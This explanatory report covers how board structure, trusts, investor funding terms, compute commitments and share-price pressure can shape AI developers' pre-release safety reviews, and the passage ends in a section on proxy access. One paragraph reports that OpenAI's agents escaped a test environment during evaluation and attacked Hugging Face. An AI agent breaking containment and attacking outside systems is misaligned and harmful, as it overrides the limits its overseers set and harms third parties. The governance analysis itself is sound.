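# Board independence and investor pressure in AI developers' safety review

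## Who owns, directs and decides at an AI developer

An AI developer is a company that trains AI models and offers them to the public, businesses or governments. Before it releases a powerful model or widens access to one, it carries out a safety review, in which staff test what the model can do and whether its safeguards hold, record the remaining risks, and send their findings to someone with the authority to sign off. Developers raise tens of billions of dollars from investors, who expect a return. Investor pressure is any influence these investors have on the company's decisions, whether through votes, contracts, threats to pull out or the share price. Boards of directors, and the trusts and committees that some developers have added to them, have some formal power to resist this pressure.

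Someone at an AI developer has to decide whether to release a model on schedule or delay it for more safety tests. Customers may be expecting the model on the first of the month, and a rival may have just released something similar, when the safety team asks for another six weeks because one set of tests gave an ambiguous result. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School described a similar choice in NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), published two days after Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, listed its shares. Is the company satisfied that the model is safe, or "should we hold off for a couple of months to do extra tests"? Waiting reduces revenue now, but releasing too early may do greater harm, much of it to people outside the company.

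### Owners, directors and executives

Shareholders own the company. They supply capital in return for a claim on the profits and, usually, a vote on who sits on the board, but they do not vote on whether to release a model. Directors sit on the board and oversee the business. Executives run the company from day to day and normally decide whether to release a model. In the ordinary arrangement, as jeanne-s (2026) describes it in a plain-language guide to the governance of OpenAI and Anthropic, shareholders elect the directors and can replace them, and the directors appoint and replace the senior executives. An investor who dislikes a delay therefore cannot overrule it directly. He has to put pressure on an executive or on the directors who could remove that executive, or sell his shares.

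Voting power in an AI developer can also be divided differently from the money invested in it, so knowing who funded the company is not enough to know who votes. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, describes a structure in which the shares without general voting rights belong mainly to strategic business partners. An entity owned by the co-founders holds a single share with 50.1% of the general vote and no claim on profits.

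Anthropic and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, have both changed who picks their directors. A trust whose members have no financial stake elects most of Anthropic's board, and a nonprofit foundation appoints all of OpenAI's. Choosing directors gives only indirect influence over a release. Anthropic's trust cannot itself dismiss the chief executive, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out; it would have to act through the directors it elects. Libnanews' *Anthropic* reports that, under the final prospectus, the trust likewise appoints and advises but does not run the business. If the trustees thought a release reckless, they could tell the directors and, as a last resort, replace those they had elected. That could easily take longer than the six weeks in dispute.

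### The steps of a safety review

A typical safety review starts with capability tests. Staff measure whether the model could help someone do serious harm, or cause it unprompted. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's own rules for deciding when a model is safe to release, covers biological and chemical research, cyber operations and AI research, and ties precautions to capability thresholds. A company in a hurry can save time by running fewer tests, or by testing an unfinished version of the model and assuming the final one will behave the same way.

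The danger can also begin before there is a release to approve. In July 2026, while OpenAI was still evaluating unreleased models, its agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, an AI platform. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring, notes that nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the board's safety committee had heard about the earlier containment failures. A board that reviews only the final release decision is too late to prevent this kind of accident.

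Testers next try to get around the safeguards, which are the model's training to refuse certain requests, the filters that scan what users type, and the limits on who gets access. A convincing test requires a nearly finished product, so this work tends to fall near the launch date. If a safeguard fails, the developer has to repair it and test again. When the launch date is fixed, that second round of testing is an obvious thing to shorten.

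Outside testers repeat some of this work without a stake in the launch, but they depend on the developer for access and time, so it matters a lot how firmly the developer has promised them either. In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI commits to working with third parties on evaluations and on stress tests of safeguards. In May 2026 it published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with Californian and European rules. There it says only that it "may solicit and obtain input". The campaign Not For Private Gain calls the newer text a watered-down version of the older one. The older framework remains in force, so OpenAI has not withdrawn the promise, but the penalties under Californian law apply to the weaker wording, which makes the campaign's worry understandable.

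Staff then write up what they found. Anthropic calls its version a Risk Report. The company's safety rulebook, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has separate parts on what the report contains, what the company may redact before publication and when outsiders review it. The board can become involved at this point, before anyone has signed off. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, the directors and the trust must approve the report if the decision to go ahead rests partly on the argument that the model adds little to dangers that exist anyway (its "marginal risk"). An independent third party must review the report if the model is "highly capable", which is a very high bar, and Anthropic judges that it has redacted the text significantly. Neither requirement applies to an ordinary release. In April 2026 Anthropic expanded the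 trust's role somewhat. The trust may now request an external review, must approve the choice of reviewers and receives regular briefings.

An internal group usually turns the evidence into a recommendation. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group assesses a model's risks and proposes safeguards. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) explains that the chief executive, or someone designated in his place, makes the decision. The person who weighs the advice is therefore also responsible for revenue and the launch date. Instead of openly overruling the advisers, an executive under pressure may only need to set their deadline.

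Anthropic's prospectus is less clear about who makes the final decision. Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law programme at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen an explicit requirement to leave such a decision to the board.

Where a developer's board reviews a model's safety before release, that review comes last. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI, the Safety and Security Committee of the foundation's board can halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds would permit it. The committee can also delay a release without a formal order. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in court that requests for more data before the final review had delayed models. Such requests are an effective check only if the directors know what to ask for. The directors serve part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public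 evidence that the foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the company.

### What directors owe, and to whom

Directors voting on a delay must follow their fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act with care and loyalty toward the company and its owners. Care means that they inform themselves before they decide. Loyalty means that they do not put their own interests, or those of a friend or another employer, ahead of the company's.

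A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people the company affects. Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company both have this form. It lets directors accept a costly delay but does not require them to put safety first. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the form makes this balancing legal but does not make directors accountable to anyone other than stockholders, which is why the company designed a trust.

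OpenAI's arrangement is stricter on paper. Its memorandum with California describes a charter provision that requires the operating company's directors to consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide on safety and security. The foundation's directors owe their duties to the foundation, its mission and the public it serves. Many people sit on both boards, and OpenAI has agreed to train them every year on the duties of each seat.

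### Independence from whom?

Stock exchange rules define an independent director as a board member with no job at the company and no material tie to it. A material tie is one that could sway the director's judgment, such as a large contract or a close relative in management. The board itself decides whether a tie is material. OpenAI is private, but it has accepted a similar test in the memorandum with California, and its operating company's board also decides who meets that test. Not For Private Gain questions the independence of two recent appointees, David Vélez and Robin Vince, because both run companies that are significant customers of OpenAI. These ties don't prove that either man would approve a model without proper scrutiny, but they show how much the "independent" label depends on who applies it.

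Listed companies in which one person or group holds most of the votes for directors, known as controlled companies, may skip some of these rules. Anthropic counts as one because of the trust's power over its board, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. It has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, who is a co-founder and the chief executive's sister, on the committee that handles nominations and corporate governance. The arrangement shields the board from investors, but in this respect it has given management a larger role in the board's work.

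The word "independent" can mean independent of management, of investors, or of the company's financial success. A director can easily have one kind of independence and lack the others.

A venture capitalist whose fund owns a tenth of a developer may well qualify as an independent director under Nasdaq's rules, which do not treat share ownership by itself as a bar to independence. She may have no ties to the managers and be unafraid to tell the chief executive to resign, but her fund's stake still gives her a reason to mind a six-week delay for safety review. Founders who control the votes can ignore outside shareholders, but they are the management and own a good part of the company. NPR puts the stake of each of Anthropic's seven co-founders at more than $20 billion.

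Independence from financial success is the hardest to find. Investors have no say in who sits on OpenAI's board, because the foundation appoints every director, but the foundation itself owns 26% of the business. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that with so many directors on both boards "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". According to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), OpenAI agreed that at least two of the foundation's directors would stay off the company's board. The two are Kolter and Paul Christiano, whose appointment the OpenAI Foundation announced in September 2026. Christiano attends the company's board as a non-voting observer.

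Anthropic's trustees have no financial stake in the company. Their independence from management is less clear, because the founders helped select the first trustees.

The same test applies to the employees who ask for the extra weeks. NPR reports that Anthropic's 5,300 employees hold an estimated $232 billion in equity, and Tallarita thinks stakes of this size could influence how staff approach decisions about safety. A safety team with shares may still want the delay, but the board cannot assume that the advice it receives comes from people with no financial stake in the decision.

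### The main developers in December 2026

Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. In June, OpenAI filed preliminary paperwork for a listing. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that the company had delayed the plan.

| Developer | Listed or private | Who elects the directors | Board body that handles safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Listed | The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of seven; shareholders elect three, and the founders hold 50.1% of that vote | Safety and risk committee |
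| OpenAI | Private | The board of the OpenAI Foundation | Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the foundation's board |
| Google | Listed through its parent, Alphabet | Alphabet's shareholders; the founders' shares carry extra votes | Alphabet's board, within its general oversight of risk |
| Meta | Listed | Shareholders; Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes | The board, within its general oversight of risk |
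| Microsoft | Listed | Shareholders, with one vote per share | The board, within its general oversight of risk |
| SpaceX, which owns xAI | Listed | Shareholders; Elon Musk holds most of the votes | The board, within its general oversight of risk |

Anthropic and OpenAI are the only public benefit corporations in this group. xAI, which develops the Grok models, adopted a similar legal form in Nevada in 2023 and dropped it in May 2024, according to the Future of Life Institute. It continued to describe itself in court as a benefit corporation for at least a year afterwards.

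## How investor pressure can reach a release decision

Investors do not vote on releases, so they can influence one only through something the decision-makers need or fear, such as the next funding round or a fall in the share price. They can apply this pressure even without the power to elect directors. OpenAI's backers had no such power in 2023, but they still pressed for Sam Altman's return after the board dismissed him. Investors may not even need to ask for a shorter safety review if the chief executive knows that new funding depends on a spring launch.

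Companies publish their financing terms more readily than their internal debates about launch dates, so the incentives those terms create are much easier to document than their effect on any particular safety review.

### The next funding round

A developer that spends more than it earns has to raise more money from investors before its cash runs out. Investors want to see growth, and a successful new model is often the best way to show it. If a safety review delays the model's release until after funding talks begin, the company must either ask for money with weaker growth figures or wait and spend its reserves.

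Fundraising gave OpenAI a strong reason to want its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, out on time. *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (The Paypers, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that OpenAI was hurrying in October 2026 to secure investors' commitments before Anthropic listed. One source said OpenAI had told investors that its growth accelerated after Astra launched. Annualised revenue had reached $50 billion, and the company projected $70 billion by the end of the year. OpenAI declined to comment. If its safety committee had held Astra back until November, the company would have had to make its case to investors without sales from the model. That incentive is not evidence that anyone cut the review of Astra short.

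Existing owners could have accepted a somewhat lower valuation. OpenAI reportedly wanted investors to value it at $1.25 trillion before their money came in. At that valuation, $30 billion buys 2.3% of the company, and at $1 trillion it would buy 2.9%. Losing access to investors' money altogether would be much worse for a company with heavy losses.

Anthropic depends less on its next funding round. By the end of September 2026 it had raised $141.1 billion since its founding and held $95.6 billion in cash and $36.3 billion in short-term investments, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026).

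### Funding with conditions attached

Investors can also write their demands into the contract. OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in October 2024 at a valuation of $157 billion. Heise's *OpenAI receives fresh money from Microsoft, Nvidia & Co* reports that the investors bought convertible bonds, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. The investors could exchange theirs for a little over 4% of the company if OpenAI met certain conditions within two years.

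The investors' main condition was that OpenAI change its structure. OpenAI was then controlled by a nonprofit, and its rules capped what investors could earn. Axios' *OpenAI raises $6.6 billion in largest VC round ever* (2024) reports that investors could ask for their money back if OpenAI had not completed its shift to a for-profit structure in time. According to Heise, they could instead try to negotiate a larger block of shares. OpenAI explained in a December 2024 post, quoted by Fortune (2024), that the change was needed because investors wanted "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness" before they would supply capital on the scale it sought.

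SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, set a similar condition for a much larger sum. In March 2025 it committed up to $40 billion, some of which it planned to pass on to co-investors. According to SoftBank's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025), it would pay $10 billion at the first closing and up to $30 billion at the second if OpenAI recapitalised by the end of the year, or in some circumstances by early 2026. Recapitalising required OpenAI to rewrite the rules on how profits flow to its investors, which it did in October. SoftBank paid its last $22.5 billion on 26 December and then held about 11% of the company, according to its *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025).

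The restructuring conditions affected safety review indirectly. They did not mention models or tests, but they gave OpenAI's board a large financial reason to change who owns the company and on what terms. California's Attorney General used the same restructuring to obtain safety commitments from OpenAI, so the result did not favor only investors.

ITPro's *OpenAI just raised $6.6bn in funding, but it drove a hard bargain* reports that Thrive Capital, the venture firm that led the 2024 round, had an option to invest another $1 billion at the same valuation if OpenAI reached an undisclosed revenue goal. If delaying a launch had pushed sales into the following year, OpenAI might have missed the goal and lost the extra investment. An option of this kind threatens a safety review more directly than a demand for ordinary shares does, even though the sum is smaller.

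Investors may also be under pressure from their own lenders. In 2026 SoftBank agreed to invest a further $30 billion in OpenAI in three equal tranches, and it borrowed the first $10 billion through a bridge facility (a short-term loan that the borrower expects to replace), according to its *Execution of Follow-on Investment (First Tranche) in OpenAI* (2026). It borrowed the second $10 billion the same way. The third tranche might close earlier if OpenAI listed its shares, according to SoftBank's *Execution of Follow-on Investment (Second Tranche) in OpenAI* (2026). A listing would have let SoftBank turn part of its stake into cash. SoftBank's shares fell 13% in a day when news broke that OpenAI was leaning towards waiting until 2027 to list (The Decoder, 2026).

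### Computing bills

Developers reserve chips and data centres years ahead, and capacity bought at short notice is expensive. CNN Chile attributes Anthropic's operating loss in the third quarter of 2026 partly to $5 billion of short-term computing, which cost considerably more than capacity under its multi-year contracts. However, suppliers often require payment under long contracts even if the developer doesn't use the machines. Under such a contract, delaying a model's release reduces revenue but not the computing bill.

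A bill creates investor pressure only when investors start to ask whether revenue will cover it, or when the supplier that issued it also owns shares in the developer.

Estimates of what Anthropic has promised to pay range from about $450 billion to nearly $900 billion because they count different things. The low figure comes from the *Wall Street Journal*'s reading of a draft prospectus, which the blog thezvi quotes. It covers cloud agreements over seven to ten years, including $111 billion for Google, $110 billion for Amazon and $31 billion for Microsoft, all payable "regardless of actual usage". Reuters counted $518 billion over a decade, about 80% of it non-cancellable or payable regardless of use. MarketWatch added potential spending under looser terms and reached $807 billion. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) warns against treating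 MarketWatch's total as fixed liabilities.

On 2 November, Anthropic reported a total of $895.4 billion in purchase and lease commitments, almost all for computing and infrastructure. National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026) notes that the total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion in possible payments under arrangements with no fixed dollar amount.

The timing of payments matters more for a release decision than their total. About $69.8 billion falls due in the 12 months after 30 September 2026, and Anthropic expects to incur about $447.5 billion before the end of 2030. Some contracts allow an exit. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, reports that Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity and that either side can cancel on 90 days' notice. But if Anthropic delayed a release by 90 days and gave notice on the first day, it would save nothing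 until the delay was over.

### What a 90-day delay would cost Anthropic

Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, proposes that before approving a launch, a board ask its finance chief to model a 90-day delay, including which computing bills would continue and what would happen to cash, forecasts and pay. He calls this a stress test and does not suggest that every safety review needs 90 days.

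Anthropic's published figures are enough for a rough version. Revenue rose from $11.56 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $16.96 billion in the third, according to The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO*. That is an increase of 46.7%. Suppose that the next quarter would have brought the same percentage growth, and that delaying a model stopped all of it. Revenue would stay at $16.96 billion when it could have reached $24.9 billion. The revenue forgone is

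16.96 × 0.467 ≈ $7.9 billion.

Earlier press figures of $16.8 billion and 45% give $7.6 billion.

Anthropic also raised about $105 billion, before fees, when it listed in November. It sold 956 million shares at $83 each, as WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports, and placed another $26 billion of shares privately. The widely reported total of $107 billion includes shares the founders sold for themselves.

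| Anthropic's resources and obligations | Amount | $7.9 billion as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
| Cash and short-term investments, 30 September 2026 | $131.9 billion | 6% |
| The same, plus the money raised in November | about $237 billion | 3% |
| Commitments due within 12 months of 30 September | $69.8 billion | 11% |
| All purchase and lease commitments | $895.4 billion | 0.9% |

Anthropic can afford to wait 90 days. If a quarter of the year's commitments came due in that time, it would owe about $17.5 billion, slightly more than its revenue. It would have to pay salaries and all other expenses out of savings, but it has more than enough to do so.

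The $7.9 billion figure is probably too high for the quarter itself. It attributes all growth to a single model, though customers would keep signing up for existing ones. It also holds revenue at the July to September average, although sales had risen further by the end of October. Rzeczpospolita's *Nvidia, Microsoft i Google stawiają na Anthropica. Nadchodzi gigantyczny debiut na giełdzie* puts annualised revenue at that point at about $81 billion, up $10 billion in a month. If growth of $10 billion a month stopped for three months, annualised revenue would fall short by an average of $15 billion, or about $3.75 billion in actual revenue over the quarter.

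Neither calculation includes what happens after the delay. If growth resumed at its old percentage rate, Anthropic would still be a quarter behind, and by the first method the next quarter's revenue would be $11.6 billion lower than without the delay. Customers who had been waiting might make up some of this difference, but others might have moved to a rival permanently.

A longer stall would be much more serious. After the first 12 months, Anthropic's commitments through 2030 average roughly $116 billion a year, while revenue at the third-quarter level would be only $68 billion a year. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) concludes that annual revenue has to grow to hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup the spending. Anthropic can easily afford a short pause, but its contracts are sized for years of rapid growth, and an executive who worries about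 losing that growth may still resist one.

### Forecasts and the share price

A listed company reports its results every quarter, and analysts publish forecasts of them. Management may have built its own forecast around a launch date. If the safety team then asks for six more weeks, some revenue moves into the next quarter and the company may miss its forecast. If it does, shareholders sell, and the executives who agreed to the delay have to explain the fall in the share price.

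The fall in the share price means later share sales will raise less money and reduces the value of staff pay, though it doesn't affect the money the company has already raised by selling shares. It may also worry lenders. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told CNBC on the day of the listing that the company would like to issue debt at some point, according to *Anthropic's blockbuster debut tests Wall Street's faith in AI boom* (2026).

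Investors can cut a company's valuation by far more than the revenue at stake. In early October 2026, prospective buyers thought Anthropic might be worth up to $2 trillion, according to The Paypers. After the company briefed them on its finances later that month, they lowered their estimates to between $1.4 trillion and $1.5 trillion. That drop of at least $500 billion is more than 60 times the revenue forgone in the delay example. Technology shares were already falling, and the briefing did not concern a safety delay, so the drop is weak evidence of how buyers would respond to one. It does show how much of Anthropic's price depends on expectations about the future, which a delay could change.

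Index funds hold a company because it belongs to an index, so they will not sell over a bad quarter. One analytics firm expected them to buy up to 30% of the Anthropic shares on offer by the end of 2026. The founders also hold a majority of the general vote, which makes it hard for other shareholders to punish management through an election. If Anthropic's executives are willing to disappoint the market, they therefore have more room to do so than most.

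Anthropic released two new models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, the day before it published the price range for its shares. Rzeczpospolita reports that, according to the company, both models had passed rigorous safety tests and staff had developed new evaluation tools beforehand. The timing was useful for selling shares, but the dates alone cannot establish whether the sale influenced the launch.

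### Shares held by executives and staff

Executives who own shares have their own financial reason to avoid a delay, even if no investor presses them. Anthropic's seven founders together hold about 10% of the company, a stake worth nearly $150 billion at the listing price. If a delay cut that price by 10%, they would lose nearly $15 billion on paper.

Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype* reports that the founders have pledged 80% of their personal equity to charity. If they keep the pledge, the charities would bear $12 billion of the $15 billion loss and the founders $3 billion. This considerably weakens the founders' personal interest in the share price, but a founder with plans for the charitable money may still want the price to rise.

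The incentive also exists at private companies, where staff usually cannot sell their shares until the company arranges a sale. Some OpenAI employees sold shares at a valuation of $86 billion in the months before the October 2024 funding round, in which investors valued the company at $157 billion. Heise reports that management wanted to offer another sale once the round had closed. Employees hoping to sell after a funding round therefore have their own reason to want a successful launch before it. Most of them do not work on safety, but those who do may have to explain to colleagues why the launch must wait.

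### Investors who are also suppliers

Amazon and Google both own shares in Anthropic and sell it computing capacity. NDTV Profit's *Alphabet, Amazon Stakes In Anthropic Boost Profit By Billions* reports that by autumn 2025 Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic and built a large network of data centres and chips for it. In one quarter, the rising value of Amazon's stake added $9.5 billion to its pretax profit. A setback at Anthropic might therefore affect Amazon's own results.

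According to InterCapital (2026), an investment firm, Amazon promised Anthropic another $25 billion in April 2026, with $5 billion upfront and up to $20 billion tied to milestones. In return, Anthropic committed to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud services over ten years. If any of the milestones depend on sales, delaying a release could hold back capital as well as revenue. At the November listing, seven companies that make chips or sell computing power, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Google, bought the $26 billion of shares in the private placement.

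The shares that Anthropic gives its strategic partners mostly carry no general vote, so an unhappy supplier among them would have to apply pressure through its contracts, for example by refusing better terms at renewal.

Suppliers have mixed interests in shortening a safety review. A cloud company with a guaranteed payment still gets its money during a delay, unlike an ordinary shareholder, and it has a lot to lose if a dangerous model running on its servers causes an accident. Suppliers that have taken on debt for a developer may be less patient. Cape Fear Advisors describes a company set up to buy Google's chips and lease them to Anthropic. That company owes about $35 billion. Broadcom, a chip designer, guarantees $29 billion of the debt and also bought Anthropic shares in November, so it has an unusually strong interest in Anthropic's ability to keep paying.

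### Whether staying private helps

Altman has given investor pressure as a reason to keep OpenAI off the stock market. On 12 September 2026, Ma (2026) reported in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* that he considered it an "ill-advised moment" to list because the company still had work to do on safety. Later that month, at OpenAI's developer conference, Altman told reporters that the company's models had become much more capable and that it had to be able to make "confident safety claims" about them before going public. He said that listing during this change could push OpenAI to put investors' expectations ahead of safety. "I don't want to put additional pressure right now," he said, according to Raj (2026) in *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public*.

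Altman's concession that shareholders might affect OpenAI's attention to safety is unusual for a chief executive, but he also had commercial reasons to delay the company's IPO. The Decoder, citing the New York Times, reports that advisers recommended a delay because technology shares were volatile and SpaceX had performed poorly since its listing. Altman wanted a valuation of $1 trillion, while OpenAI was making heavy losses and the number of ChatGPT users had stopped growing. He also told staff that AI that improves itself might change the world in surprising ways, and that it could be better to be private while that happened. The Decoder was sceptical in *OpenAI's IPO slips as Altman tells staff to expect a public offering* (2026), noting that Anthropic's growth looked stronger and that OpenAI risked a disappointing valuation.

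Altman could be right about the pressure whatever his motives. A stronger objection is that OpenAI still needed capital. When he spoke, it was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. In OpenAI's earlier rounds, private investors negotiated refund rights and conditions that no ordinary buyer of listed shares could obtain. By staying private, OpenAI avoids quarterly forecasts but still depends on a few very large backers.

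The best argument for listing is that it can let a developer turn down private backers whose terms would interfere with safety review. Anthropic can do this because it raised more than $100 billion in November, much of it from investors who each bought a tiny part of the company and have no individual leverage over it.

Listing also forces a company to disclose more. Fortune (2026) expected a public OpenAI to have to reveal much more about its finances and cash burn, and perhaps about the risks of its products. Anthropic's filings have already let outsiders estimate the cost of a delay. The Standard reports that the November amendment also revealed possible changes to the company's safety rulebook, which would require human review of some research and development decisions. Fortune also warned that demands for quarterly results could complicate OpenAI's mission. Altman thinks it would be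 "kind of bad for the world" if OpenAI waited too long to list.

Which arrangement is safer probably depends on how soon the company needs more money. Anthropic can ignore a bad quarter because it has large reserves and its founders control the general vote. A listed developer with little cash and no controlling founder would need more money from investors who judge it every quarter.

### Earnings pressure and safety in other industries

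Researchers have studied these incentives for longer in other industries. Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005), in *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting*, surveyed 401 financial executives and interviewed 20 more. About 80% said they would cut discretionary spending, such as research, advertising or maintenance, to meet an earnings target, and about 55% said they would delay a new project even if this meant a small loss of value. The survey didn't check what executives had actually done, but few would falsely say they were willing to harm their own company.

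In *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, Caskey and Ozel (2017) matched injury records from American workplaces with analysts' forecasts of the owners' earnings. They focused on firms that met the forecast exactly or just beat it, since these were the most likely to have strained to reach it. Injury and illness rates at these firms were roughly 5 to 15% higher than at firms that missed the forecast or beat it comfortably. The same firms had heavier workloads and unusually low discretionary spending, as one would expect if managers saved money at the expense of safety. The study is observational, so some other difference between the firms could explain part of the gap.

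*Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety* (Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw, 2021) followed American workplaces after private equity firms bought their parent companies and took them off the stock market. These firms buy companies with investors' money and usually a lot of debt. Injury rates fell by more than a tenth after the buyouts and stayed lower. One possible reason is that the companies no longer had to meet quarterly forecasts. But a buyout also brings new managers and new equipment, and the study cannot fully separate their effects from those of the change in ownership.

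Research on nursing homes suggests the opposite. *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell, Yannelis and Gupta, 2024) used American patient records to compare homes owned by private equity firms with others. Patients do not choose homes at random, so the researchers used how far patients lived from each home to isolate the effect of ownership. Private equity ownership raised mortality among short-stay patients by about 11%, and nurse staffing declined. These owners had no quarterly forecast to meet, but they had strong financial incentives, and patients could not easily judge the quality of care before they arrived.

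AI releases resemble the nursing homes in this respect. Customers cannot see whether a developer ran a second round of tests on its safeguards, and much of the harm from an omitted test would fall on people who never bought the product. Factory injuries, by contrast, often raise the employer's insurance costs and come to light quickly. An AI developer might therefore have even less financial reason to be careful than the firms in the injury studies. But a developer could lose its whole business if its model caused a catastrophe, and safety reviews attract far more public attention than factory maintenance. The studies make it likely that financial pressure affects AI safety reviews to some degree, but they offer no way to calculate how much, and they do not establish that private ownership would prevent this effect.

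### Pressure from rivals, customers and governments

Changing a developer's ownership will not remove pressure that would exist without outside investors. A nonprofit laboratory with a large endowment could still lose researchers and users to a rival that released a better model. According to a reading of Anthropic's prospectus on thezvi, the company expects to lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to improve AI, and it will not slow down alone. Anthropic would still have those worries if it had no outside investors.

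Rivalry and investor pressure reinforce each other. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic's successful listing increased the pressure on OpenAI to move quickly towards its own. When a competitor releases a strong model, a developer may lose customers and then face pressure from investors who expected it to keep them.

Customers can press for a release date because a salesperson has promised them one. In the year to September 2026, more than 11,900 customers each brought Anthropic at least $100,000, and some of them may have built their own plans around the next model. They can cancel or go elsewhere, but they have no say over the directors. A company can reduce this pressure by not promising delivery before the safety review is complete. Governments can push for early access as buyers or for a delay as regulators, and unlike investors, they can use the law.

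An executive may feel several of these pressures at once. When a developer shortens a safety review just after a rival's launch, outsiders would need more specific evidence, such as a funding deadline or a revenue target in a contract, before they could attribute the decision to investors. Not all investors want faster releases, and some have asked companies for more safety work.

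## Staggered boards, proxy access and supervoting shares

Shareholders who think a company's safety review is too slow or too hasty can sell their shares or try to replace the directors. The company's charter and bylaws, state law and federal voting rules determine how many votes and how much time it takes to replace them. A board has more reason to listen to shareholders if they could remove it next month than if they had to wait two years.

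### How shareholders replace directors

Directors of a listed company stand for election at its annual meeting. Few shareholders attend, and most vote by proxy, filling in a card that tells someone else how to vote their shares. The board usually nominates one candidate for each seat, so most elections are uncontested. A shareholder who prefers other candidates has to nominate them and campaign for them in a proxy contest. The US Chamber of Commerce put the cost of recent contests at larger companies at $4 million to $14 million, according to a federal appeals court ruling, *Bus. Roundtable v. Sec. & Exch. Comm'n* (Ginsburg, 2011).

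If every director stands for election each year, a challenger can win the whole board at a single meeting. Shareholders may be able to act sooner. The Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors* (2024), which applies to Anthropic and many other large American companies, normally lets the holders of a majority of the voting shares remove a director "with or without cause". But they need an occasion to vote, and many companies make it hard to call a special meeting between annual ones.

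### Staggered boards

A staggered board has several classes of directors, usually three, and shareholders elect only one class each year. Delaware allows up to three classes.

If a board has nine directors in three classes, a challenger that wins every contested seat holds three seats after the first annual meeting, and the other directors can outvote its candidates six to three. After the second meeting it holds six seats and controls the board. If the meetings take place every May and the challenger starts campaigning in June, it gains control after 23 months. If all nine directors were elected every year, it would need 11 months and one victory.

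The second election may be harder to win than the first. Some of the challenger's supporters will have sold their shares by then, and the remaining directors will have had a year to win back the others. Those directors may also have fixed the original problem, in which case the challenger will have achieved something without taking control.

Removing directors between elections would be quicker, but under the Delaware Code, shareholders of a company with a staggered board can do this only for cause, unless the charter says otherwise. Cause generally means serious misconduct, so a disagreement about a launch date would not be enough. A company cannot keep this protection once it has returned to annual elections. VAALCO Energy tried to, but a Delaware judge, Travis Laster, held its rule invalid, as *Doubling Down on Plain Language* (2017) recounts.

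If a staggered board is poorly drafted, a challenger may be able to win a majority at a single meeting by adding seats. The bylaws set the number of directors unless the charter does, and shareholders can usually amend the bylaws. A challenger who has won three of nine seats could propose four new ones. If the company's rules also let shareholders fill them, the challenger could have seven of 13 seats after that meeting. Companies can prevent this by fixing the size of the board in the charter.

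Phillips 66, an American oil refiner, had only four board seats up for election in 2025 because its board was staggered. The activist investor Elliott Management won two of them, according to Diligent's *Proxy Season Review 2025* (2025). Most activists who gain seats do so through a settlement the company offers before a vote. A staggered board makes it easier for the company to refuse to settle, since the existing directors would keep their majority even if they lost every contested seat at the next meeting.

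Large American companies have mostly abandoned staggered boards this century. *Board declassification, firm value, and long-term focus* counts more than 400 listed firms that did so over about 15 years, many of them at shareholders' request. But according to KSL, Anthropic plans to adopt a staggered board once most of its co-founders have left and their special voting share has lapsed.

### Proxy access

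Proxy access is the right of long-standing shareholders to list their own candidates on the company's ballot, so they don't have to run a separate campaign. *Proxy Access* (Gregory, Grapsas and Holland, 2020) examined the rules of 644 companies that offer it and found that they mostly use the same terms. Under these terms, a shareholder must have owned at least 3% of the company for three years, and up to 20 shareholders can combine their holdings to reach the 3%. The shareholder or group can nominate candidates for up to 20% of the board seats, and usually for at least two.

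At a company worth $1.5 trillion, roughly Anthropic's value when it listed, 3% costs

0.03 × $1.5 trillion = $45 billion.

Twenty shareholders with equal stakes would each need to hold $2.25 billion in shares for three years. Very few investors other than the largest fund managers can hold that much in one company. Someone who bought shares in Anthropic on the day it listed would not meet a three-year requirement until November 2029.

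Proxy access cannot give shareholders control of the board. Companies usually limit access nominees to 20% of the board or two seats, whichever is greater, so the limit on a board of nine is two. Most companies also count directors elected this way towards the limit for the next two or three years, which prevents shareholders from adding two more at every meeting. Nominations typically have to arrive at least 120 days before the anniversary of the previous year's proxy statement. A shareholder who learned of a rushed safety review after that date would have to wait for the following year's election to nominate anyone through proxy access.

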